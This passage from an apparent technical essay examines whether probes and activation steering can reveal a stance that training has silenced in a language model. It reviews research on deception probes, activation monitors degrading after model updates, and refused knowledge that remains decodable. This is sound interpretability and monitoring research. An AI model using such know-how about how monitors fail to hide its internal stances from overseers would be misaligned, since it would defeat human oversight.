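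The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for a sink and a toilet. Visualisations suggest that the ordinary probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and that the one for buildings often responded to an upper corner of the picture, possibly because it detected sky there.

The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. The ordinary probe selected the images for its counterpart, so the two were bound to have something in common. A photograph that a probe misclassifies as a horse may also show a cow, which shares real features with a horse. Image networks may also differ from language models. But the developer could easily copy the procedure by collecting and reading requests that the early advertising model accepted without complaint but that the probe scores as objectionable. If nearly all of them mention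 undecided voters, the probe has learned to detect that topic.

### Writing both stances on every topic

A dataset can include both stances on every topic in equal numbers, as Hu and colleagues did with left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same headlines. A probe then can't infer the stance from the topic, but it can still use the wording, since objections probably contain more words like "not" and "wrong" than defences do. Adding negated and paraphrased versions of each text helps to rule that out, because negation reverses the stance while barely changing the words, and a paraphrase keeps the stance while changing most of them.

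Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied this idea to pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups. In some pairs one statement negated the other, while others paired independent claims, for example that women are too emotional to lead and that they lead effectively in many fields. In the set made only of negations, "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so the word alone was almost useless for telling them apart.

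Their probe used no labels for harm. They appended "Yes" and "No" to each statement and, following a method called contrast-consistent search, fitted a direction that minimises

$$\left(p^{+} + p^{-} - 1\right)^2 + \min\left(p^{+}, p^{-}\right)^2$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores, between 0 and 1, for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term makes the two scores add up to about 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the result as the model's internal estimate of whether the statement is true. That is a generous reading, and they note earlier findings that such probes can latch on to irrelevant cues.

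To check the scores, the researchers defined a contradiction index, which multiplies the two "Yes" scores in a pair, multiplies the two "No" scores, and adds the products. Suppose each "No" score is 1 minus the "Yes" score. If "Yes" gets 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, the index is about 0.20. If "Yes" gets 0.85 and 0.88, it is about 0.77. A probe that detected only the topic would give both statements the same score, so its index could not fall below 0.5. In layers where the scores separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median index for models with at least 2 billion weights was 0.41, slightly below that minimum.

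In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" shifted the index by 0.322 on average, whereas switching between negated and rephrased pairs shifted it by only 0.073. The scores therefore depended on the meaning of "not" and not just on an extra word in the sentence. This analysis covers only layers with at least 62.5% accuracy, about half the layers in the larger models and a fifth in the smaller ones.

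No one had suppressed a stance in these models for the experiment. For the advertising model, a comparable set would contain "It is wrong to target undecided voters", the same sentence with "not wrong", and paraphrases of both sentences that avoid the word "not". The probe's score should reverse when the sentence is negated and stay the same when it is paraphrased.

Training a probe on data that separates its target from a confound can improve it considerably. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether lie probes were tracking compliance with instructions instead of truth. It reports that nearly all earlier probes scored below chance, while a probe trained on data designed to separate the two did much better.

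### What random labels can and cannot rule out

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

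A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on real parts of speech may therefore reflect little more than its greater capacity to memorise. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the 71.2% score shows that the linear probe also memorised a lot. Rank limits, weight penalties and smaller training sets could all improve selectivity, but only at some settings. Dropout, the most popular safeguard at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity for the neural networks.

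The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard check, but they drew criticism early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a task in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb is nothing like natural language, and that the best model for such a task is one that only memorises.

A stance probe can rely on the topic and still pass a shuffled-label control, because shuffling all the labels breaks their link with both the topic and the stance. In the worked example, a probe that relies on the topic alone scores 90% on new requests with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. Its selectivity is 40 points, which looks excellent.

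The solution is to shuffle labels only within a topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average advantage in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

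For the advertising model, the developer would shuffle the objections among requests aimed at undecided voters and, separately, among all other requests. In the worked example, a topic detector would score 90% with both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

A baseline trained on the text alone can be much simpler than the text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one on sequences of three to five characters, alongside a shuffled-label control. Such a baseline is most informative on texts whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probed models for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, included 220 requests with misleading wording. On these, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a baseline that only counted words.

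### Testing on new topics, layers and prompts

A held-out-topic test checks whether a probe works on topics that weren't in its training data. Failure is harder to interpret than success, which is good evidence that the probe has found something general unless the new topics share a confound with the old ones, as Frank's did.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on six topics, including crime, immigration and race. They then looked for neurons, individual units inside a layer, whose activity differed strongly between the two versions. Some general neurons differed on all six topics, while topic-specific neurons differed only on particular ones. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the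 original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. Copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic concerned. Fine-tuning created these stances, so naturally learned ones may be organised differently. But if an objection to political advertising depended mostly on topic-specific neurons, a probe trained on other subjects could miss it, and a failed test would not prove that the objection was absent.

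Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a layer, even when measured on separate data. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. They suggest that the first layer may simply make the word's identity easier to read. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that in several late layers of their image network, moving activations along the dog direction did not particularly favour the dog breeds. They attribute this to a poor match between the direction and the concept, rather than a failure to separate the images.

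The prompts used to train a probe may affect its performance more than the layer does. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each training text began with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, or a variation on that pair of instructions, followed by a plain factual statement. They varied the instructions, the set of facts, the tokens used and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUC, and the layer only 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. The Gemma comparison included only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the 2.7% doesn't cover early layers, where Gilg and colleagues found that a probe for preferences did much worse.

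With the default instructions, the probe's AUC was 0.374 on one dataset of lies about facts the model knew, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Testing only on held-out examples from the same dataset would therefore have made deception detection look nearly solved.

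A stance probe often depends on instructions in the same way a deception probe does. If a researcher produces training texts by telling a model to argue for or against political advertising, the probe could learn to detect the instruction's wording or the role it assigns. A prudent researcher would use several differently worded pairs of instructions and reserve some for testing.

### When the prompt contains the answer

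An instruction can also put the concept a probe is meant to detect into the prompt. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked whether forbidding a model to mention something removes it from the activations or only from the reply. The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "describe an arctic environment", sometimes telling it to include a white bear and sometimes telling it not to mention one. They trained probes for 17 such concepts and applied them at every layer.

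When told not to mention a concept, the model never named it, but the probes still found it easily. Ramnauth and Scassellati concluded that suppressing a concept in the output leaves much of it in place internally. But their figures suggest that much of the effect came simply from the probe detecting the words "white bear" in the prompt. At layer 0, where each activation represents a word before any layer has processed it, the average probe score was 0.802 for both "include" and "do not mention", against 0.219 when the prompt did not name the concept. At the last layer the scores were 0.870, 0.846 and 0.258, so processing by all 32 layers barely changed them.

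The researchers anticipated this objection and also forbade concepts by description, telling the model not to mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. The average score was 0.553 with these instructions and 0.138 without any. The name therefore can't be the only cause, but a description still puts the concept into the prompt.

They also reported that banned concepts leaked into the replies, with the similarity in meaning between reply and concept rising from 0.273 to 0.285. But telling the model to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, gave a similarity of 0.297, so the increase can't be attributed to the ban on that particular concept.

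The experiment tested instructions rather than training. A developer who suppresses a stance through training doesn't add a sentence about it to later prompts, so the layer 0 result does not directly apply. But deployed models often have standing instructions. If the advertising model's instructions told it not to comment on the ethics of a request, a probe might detect an objection in any model given the same text, including a control model. The tests should leave such instructions out or give them to the control model too.

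Comparing the probe with one trained at layer 0 is an easy precaution. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used such a comparison to show that input features alone were enough to pass a supposed test of whether models can report on their own internal states. For the advertising model, the comparison has to use the tokens of the request. The last token before the reply is the same for every request, so its layer 0 activation is also the same, and a probe there would score at chance even if the wording of the request revealed the label.

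## Comparing a model before and after the training that silenced it

All the tests so far can run on a single version of a model. To find out what suppression did, the developer has to probe both the early advertising model and the later one. The developer can apply the early version's probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one on the later version's activations, still with the early version's objections as labels (a refitted probe). If the stance is still there but has moved to another direction, the frozen probe can fail. The refitted probe can succeed even when the stance has gone, because it can rely on any difference in activations between the two kinds of request.

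Researchers compared the internals of original and trained models before they applied the method to opinions. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers had used a linear probe to find vectors in the model's weights that push its output towards insults and swearing. Training barely changed these vectors, and every parameter in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. But the same prompts now activated the vectors less, because many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxic output back by reactivating the vectors. Toxic wording is not a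 stance, and a vector stored in the weights stays there whether or not anything triggers it, so the result is better evidence of what training does to weights than of what a probe would find in the activations.

### What a frozen probe can miss

Suppose the requests that drew an objection differ from the others along one direction in the early version and along another direction, at an angle θ to the first, in the later version. The frozen probe responds only to the part of the difference that still lies along its own weights. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the cost. Let d′ be the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within a group. If both groups form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal size, the rotation multiplies d′ by cos θ, so that

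$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d' \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 on the early version would score 0.92 after a rotation of 30 degrees, 0.79 after 60 degrees and 0.5 after 90. Past a right angle, it would rank the requests in reverse.

A moderate rotation should therefore do little harm to a probe, which is what Tsatsos found. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from a stronger model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On the reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that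 refitted probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone. That expectation assumes that activations form round clouds, which real activations don't, and part of the rotation apparently went into directions that the probe ignores.

Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety direction. So if a developer found that the direction for the objection had rotated by 30 degrees, the rotation alone would not be evidence that the training had affected the objection in particular.

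Much of the change in a probe direction may happen when a base model is first trained into an assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the direction for whether a prompt looks like a test had a cosine of 0.72 between the base and later versions, an angle of about 44 degrees. Among the later versions, the cosine was at least 0.998. The directions for some properties also change more than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) found that the direction for truthfulness transferred well from base to post-trained models, but the direction for refusal did not. An objection to a request probably has more in common with a refusal than with a judgment of truth.

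Other frozen probes have performed much worse than those of Tsatsos. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted four kinds of probe on two chat models and tested them after twelve kinds of update, at six layers each. When the update was fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. When the update only stored the weights at lower precision, AUC fell that much in about 2% of cases. Across all updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data and 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

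The probe for personal data degraded most after fine-tuning that targeted personal data, so a stance probe might also degrade after training that suppresses the stance. But fine-tuning on safety left the refusal probe comparatively stable, so training that changes a behaviour doesn't always break the matching probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports more damage, with fine-tuning on refusals lowering the AUC of ordinary probes by roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on Qwen2.5-3B. Both studies used prompts from the same test suite. Because the results vary this much, a developer can't tell from the type of training whether a frozen probe still works.

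Reinforcement learning can also make a probe less accurate, even when the reward does not encourage this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a memory task in which the prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and then asks for one name's task. A probe fitted on the base model identified the right task with an accuracy of 0.864. During reinforcement learning on programming problems, the accuracy of this frozen probe fell to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from the frozen probe no longer matching the model. The refitted probe's decline could mean that some of the information was lost, or that it became harder to read with a weighted sum. Not every run has this effect. In the reinforcement learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined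 in a preliminary test, activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model.

The experiments of Luo and colleagues suggest how such drift can arise without any training pressure on the representation a probe reads. Each weight update is partly random because it depends on which examples are in the batch, and these random steps add up. When the researchers changed the training objective so that rules the model had already stopped producing no longer contributed to the updates, the internal representation of those rules still faded on the same schedule. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the fading and could prevent it. A stance that disappears late in a long training run may therefore have been lost because of the run's length rather than the examples meant to suppress it.

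### Shifted scores and a risky repair

After a model is trained further, a frozen probe can also rank prompts about as well as before while its scores shift relative to its cutoff. In the study by Tsatsos, the base-model probes at their default cutoff flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Applied to the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUC on that prompt set changed by no more than 0.042. Because the scores had shifted upwards overall, someone who looked only at the share flagged would have thought that the reasoning models represented the prompts as more harmful.

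The developer can correct for this by scoring some neutral requests, such as requests for recipes, in both versions. For each version separately, calibrate every score as

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean score on neutral requests}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on neutral requests}}$$

and then compare the average z of requests that used to draw an objection with that of matched requests that did not. If recipes and advertisements all moved together, the calibration removes the shift. If only the advertisements moved, the shift remains visible, and training has changed something about how the model represents advertising requests in general. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, standardised each version's activations with statistics from the same labelled texts on which the probes were trained. That is a good way to test whether a direction transfers, but it would hide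 a shift that affected every advertising request equally.

When a frozen probe fails, researchers can repair it without labels. They run the same prompts through both versions of the model, fit a matrix that maps the later version's activations as closely as possible onto the early version's, and apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 111 cases where a probe had deteriorated, and in every one it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations failed badly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a similar map restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone undid only about half of the drift, so the angle between two directions leaves out much of what changed.

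This repair can make the frozen probe detect a stance that training has erased. Suppose training erased the stance in the earlier worked example, where objections and mentions of undecided voters are both present or both absent in 90% of requests. A map fitted on those requests learns to reconstruct the early version's activations, including the part that carried the objection. The best remaining predictor of that part is the audience, so the map reconstructs it from the mention of undecided voters, and the frozen probe detects an objection. The developer should fit the map on unrelated text and check that it restores the accuracy of a few other probes, such as ones for sentiment or politeness. Even then, unrelated text may vary too little along the stance direction for the map to reconstruct it well.

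### What a refitted probe can find by mistake

Refitting the probe on the updated model avoids the problem of drift. Duan found that retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases tested. But a refitted probe can detect a distinction that the later training introduced. To silence the objection, the developer fine-tunes the model on the requests that used to provoke it, and the model may learn to recognise those requests as a class in order to answer them without objecting. A refitted probe would then separate them from other requests even if no trace of the old stance remained.

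An informal experiment, which trained a response into Llama 3 8B Instruct and then trained it away, shows how readily training supplies such a distinction. The model read invented details about a user, such as gender, education and age, followed by a request to explain some topic. It learned to use "surprise" or a related word in its explanation if the details satisfied a particular decision tree. Before this training, a linear probe predicted whether the details satisfied the tree with 74% accuracy, since single details such as gender correlate with the outcome. After 100,000 training examples, the probe reached 100% at layer 13.

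The experimenter then trained the model to give only ordinary explanations, regardless of the user's details. The word almost disappeared from the replies, but probes were still about 90% accurate. When the experimenter extended training to 10,000 examples, probe accuracy at the best layer averaged 85% over two runs. Fine-tuning the model to stop giving the response had clearly not undone the training that produced it.

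A result of 85% or 90% is harder to interpret here, because the model might still work through the whole decision tree with some noise, or through only a few of its branches. Probes for the separate branches gave messy results. The experimenter regretted using real attributes, because the model already does something with a user's age and gender, which makes the baseline less clear. In the comments, a reader suggested repeating the test with methods designed to erase knowledge. The experimenter declined, saying the setup was not well designed, and guessed that probes would do poorly after one such method. An arbitrary rule about user details is also very different from a stance. The experiment does have a baseline from before the response existed, which most studies of silenced content lack. That baseline was 74%, which makes the final 85% much less impressive than it would look alone.

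A refitted probe may also pick up only information in the text. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Post-training made the answers worse on average, with d′ falling by 0.34, while probes separated the two kinds of text well in every version. However, a classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. On short chat messages, its d′ was 1.73, against a median of 1.35 for the probes. So although the pattern resembles suppression, the probes showed only that information in the text had reached the models' activations, not that the models had formed a judgment about authorship and kept it back.

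Several base models in the same study judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" poorly, although probes separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly. In this case, post-training improved the answers. As with the probes for public opinion, the gap between probe and answer existed without any suppression.

Laubrock also copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions to find where the change in the authorship answers came from. From the middle layers on, the change was in the activations at the tokens after the text, not at the tokens of the text itself. A developer who reads a probe at only one position could therefore get an incomplete result. The later advertising model might still represent the request as objectionable at the words "undecided voters" but not at the last token before the reply, so it would be better to run the comparison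 at both.

### Answers that models refuse to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, applied probes trained on base models to tuned versions that refuse to express the content being probed. They asked three chat models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Yi-6B-Chat, about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. Typical questions asked for the average IQ of a country's population or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The models usually refused, so the researchers used prompts that got them to answer anyway, and used the resulting numbers as labels. The researchers do not claim that any of these numbers is true.

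The activations came from a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation. Ridge probes on its last token predicted the numbers the models had refused to give well. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, it was around 0.7 on most attributes in the larger Gemma model and often around 0.6 in the other two. The probes did worse for political figures and invented names.

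Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes on each base model, using the model's own answers as labels, and applied them unchanged to the tuned version. For many attributes of countries and occupations, these probes predicted the answers the tuned model refused to give about as well as probes fitted on the tuned model itself, but for others they did much worse. The researchers also had each tuned model compare pairs of entities, for example by asking which of two countries has more income inequality, and ranked the entities by its choices. In the larger Gemma model, the probe's predictions for the IQ and the share of women in different occupations had a rank correlation above 0.7 with these rankings. The researchers concluded that tuning leaves the refused information in place and that the models use it.

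The numbers could have another source. Suppose the model represents how rich each country is but nothing about IQ, and when prompted for an IQ, it produces a number that follows wealth. A probe could then predict that number from the representation of wealth. The probe would transfer from the base model to the tuned one, since both represent wealth, and it would match the pairwise choices, since the model would make those on the same basis. All three findings could therefore arise even if the model had no stored answer for tuning to suppress.

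The partial correlation gives a way to check. If p is the probe's prediction, y the model's answer and g the country's wealth, the correlation that remains once wealth is held constant is

$$r_{py \cdot g} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{pg}\, r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

If prediction and answer have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with wealth, the partial correlation controlling for wealth is −0.05, so wealth accounts for the whole relationship. If each has a correlation of only 0.6 with wealth, the partial correlation is 0.69, and the probe must be picking up something else as well. The main analysis by Shrivastava and Holtzman does not control for wealth, the most obvious candidate, or for others such as region, education or life expectancy. One of their results is consistent with this concern: probes on the prompts that obtained the refused answers usually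 did better than probes on the neutral sentence. The researchers acknowledge that models may partly make up a number in response to the prompt.

They also chose the best layer for each attribute using the same held-out entities they used to compute the final score. With 40 held-out entities and 40 useless layers that were independent of one another, the best layer would still show a correlation of about a third by luck. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller than that. Luck can't explain a correlation of 0.8, but it could account for a fair part of the weaker correlations.

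The evidence that the models use the information is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The pairwise question about income inequality is another way of asking for the same attribute, and the models had to be led past a refusal there too. No one removed the direction to see whether the choices changed. The conclusion may still be right, and the transfer from base models is good evidence that tuning preserved whatever the probes read. An equivalent result for the advertising model would show that the later version still represents which requests are about undecided voters, which hardly anyone would doubt. A number that a model refuses to give about an occupation is also closer to a belief or a stereotype than to a stance for or against something.

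### When there is no earlier version to compare

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* that alignment training often blocks an answer the model has already formed. They call this the alignment veto. They gave 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and when a model refused to answer, they recorded the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers. On 29 sensitive questions, these probabilities matched the surveys slightly better than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two scores come from different sets of responses, so the refused questions may just have been easier to match.

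The probes used by Zahraei and colleagues detected differences between countries in early layers, but in late layers they predicted worse than a constant guess. The researchers take this as a sign that alignment training reverses the cultural information on its way to the output. However, an overfitted probe would also do worse than a constant guess, and probes on the late layers of the base models might give the same result. The 26 models include base versions, but the researchers probed only aligned ones, and they acknowledge that this leaves the role of alignment training uncertain.

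Reading the output probabilities is still worthwhile, and it takes less work than fitting a probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a hypothetical model that scores two possible answers. It always gives the first a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses the first answer, so its replies don't show which answer is correct, but anyone who can see the scores can tell every time. The later advertising model might likewise begin every reply with the advertisement, yet give an opening such as "I'd rather not" a probability of one in a thousand on some requests and one in a million on others. If the probability is higher on the requests that the early version objected to, the objection has left a trace in the output, although this trace needs checking against other models, as a probe result does.

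### A comparison that separates the explanations

The developer could tell most of these explanations apart by comparing four models. The first two are the early and later versions. The third is a control model, ideally a copy saved before the model learned to object, put through the same suppression training. The fourth is a copy of the early version trained for the same number of steps on something unrelated, to show how much a frozen probe deteriorates through ordinary drift. If the calibrated gap between the two kinds of request fell from 3.0 to 1.2 in the silenced model and from 3.0 to 1.4 in the fourth model, ordinary drift would explain most of the decline.

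The developer then applies the frozen probe to all four and fits a new probe on each, using the early version's labels. The requests should be balanced across audiences, and the test topics should be absent from the training data, for the reasons given earlier. In the table, "high" means close to the probe's score on the early version, and "low" means close to chance.

| Frozen probe, later version | Refitted probe, later version | Control model | What the pattern supports |
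|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both probes low | What the probe read in the early version survived, roughly in place |
| Low | High | Both probes low | It may have survived and moved; a map fitted on unrelated text should restore the frozen probe |
| Low | High | Refitted probe high | The requests themselves or the suppression training supply the difference; no evidence of survival |
| High | High | Both probes high | The probes read topic or wording |
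| High AUC, but all advertising scores shifted | High | Both probes low | The ranking survived; neutral requests show whether the shift is general drift |
| AUC well below 0.5 | High | Both probes low | The order has reversed, perhaps because the model's view changed |
| Low | Low | Both probes low | The stance is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it at that layer and token |

The result in the last row needs to be checked against probes for unrelated properties. If those also fail on the later version, the layer or the data may be at fault, and the result is only weak evidence about the stance. The first row is the strongest result available, but it shows only that a representation survived. The early version could have had that representation without endorsing the objection.

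None of these studies ran the whole comparison on a stance. Tam's study of Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training is closest in subject, and the surprise-word experiment is closest in design. One reason is probably the cost of another training run for each of the third and fourth models. Also, only a developer is likely to have a copy of the model from before the objection arose.

The control model also has a weakness in the second and third rows. It never objected, so it already writes plain advertisements when the suppression training begins, and that training may barely change its weights. The silenced model receives much larger updates on the same examples and could learn to recognise the troublesome requests as a class, while the control does not. The refitted probe would then score high on the silenced model and low on the control, the same result as if the stance had survived.

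To guard against this, the developer can save checkpoints throughout the suppression training, fit a probe on each, and test it on the next. If the stance only moved, each probe should be accurate both on its own checkpoint and on the next. If the stance vanished and training later supplied a new distinction, accuracy should dip in between, though the dip will be visible only if the checkpoints are close enough together. Most of the checkpoints should come from the start of the run, because suppression took hold early in the experiments of Luo and colleagues.

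## Steering a silenced model and what restored speech shows

Even if a probe finds the objection in the silenced advertising model and not in the control model, the objection may no longer affect what the silenced model writes. Activation steering tests this by changing the model's activations to see whether it objects again. However, steering can also put an objection into a model that never had one, and the two cases can produce the same text, so a renewed objection alone doesn't show that the objection was there all along.

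### Adding, ablating and amplifying a direction

The researcher takes a direction, such as a probe's weights or a difference of means, and divides it by its length to get a unit vector v. Adding it to an activation h gives

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

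Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's entire component along the objection direction. If two requests have components of 5 and 3, adding −3v leaves 2 and 0, and ablation leaves 0 and 0. But if ordinary requests, such as recipes, have a component of about 3, ablation pushes every request well below normal and may disturb the text for reasons unrelated to objections. Subtracting (h · v − 3)v instead sets every request's component to 3, the ordinary level.

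Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, also describe amplification, which multiplies the existing component by 1 + a:

$$h' = h + a\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

They point out that amplification can't induce a feature that is absent, which makes it attractive for testing a silenced stance. The researcher should again measure the component from its ordinary level. Suppose it is 1.2 above that level on requests that used to draw an objection and 0.2 above it on matched requests. With a = 4, these become 6 and 1. If training had erased the difference between the two kinds of request, amplification would have nothing to enlarge. But it would enlarge a topic confound just as readily, so the direction has to come from balanced data.

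The researcher then chooses a layer to steer. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried steering at every layer of five models to reduce unnecessary use of tools such as web search. The layers they selected were all between 45% and 60% of the way through the network. Researchers often ablate at every layer instead, because later layers could otherwise add the component back.

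Finally, the researcher generates replies at several steering strengths and has people or another model score them. The probe that supplied the direction should not score them, because adding αv raises that probe's score by α times the length of its weight vector, whatever the model writes. In *RAPTOR* (2026), steering almost always pushed the probe's probability to an extreme target, but the researchers evaluated the text separately because reaching that target did not guarantee good output.

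### Why the most accurate probe may steer poorly

A direction that works well for a probe can work less well for steering, because a probe only has to separate two groups of activations, while steering has to change what later layers compute. Suppose the first number in an activation is s + n, where s is the stance (+1 or −1) and n varies with the length of the request, and the second number is n alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and recovers s exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), because n averages the same in both groups. If later layers read the stance from the first number only, a step of length 1 moves that number by 1 along the difference of means but by 0.71 along the probe's direction. The step along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which tracks the request's length.

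The two directions often point nearly the same way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between them for compassion in a Llama model. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80.

Chen and colleagues compared a probe's direction with the difference of means on Llama 3.1 70B. The probe was better at distinguishing the start of a code call from the start of ordinary reasoning, with an AUC of 1.000 against 0.945, but its direction was worse for steering. When they used each direction, scaled to the same length, to discourage code calls, the model made 1.235 calls per maths problem with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the difference of means. The probe's direction steered only somewhat better than a random direction, which left 1.680 calls, or the direction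 from a probe trained on shuffled labels, which left 1.755.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes that the effect of steering depends mostly on which output words the added direction makes more likely, and that a direction can separate two groups without making the relevant words more likely. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviours between how far apart the contrasting examples were and how well steering worked. If the probe's direction fails to bring back the objection, the developer should therefore try the difference-of-means direction before concluding anything about the stance.

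### Why strong steering damages the text

Transformer layers rescale each activation to a standard size before using it. If αv is perpendicular to the original activation and equally long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. If αv is three times as long, the original content shrinks to 32%. With a large enough α, the later layers receive nearly the same input for every request, so the model's output depends little on what the user asked.

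As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength in Llama 3.1 8B, the target trait became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. In their main comparison, an AI judge rated the coherence of steered replies at 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for replies to a prompt that simply asked for the behaviour.

Steering that works can also be far stronger than anything that occurs naturally in the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Qwen model examples of verbs changed from present to past tense, and a Llama model examples of English words translated into Spanish. In some prompts they scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, then tried to restore the task by steering. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference between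 intact and scrambled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama.

For comparison, the researchers copied the final token's activations from the intact prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The full-sized steering vectors produced 54% and 82% of that effect, but less than 2% when scaled down to natural size. But copying the model's real activation at the chosen layer alone also did almost nothing. So a natural-sized vector at one layer can fail even when the model has the information elsewhere. An oversized vector can also work without returning the model to a state it would reach by itself.

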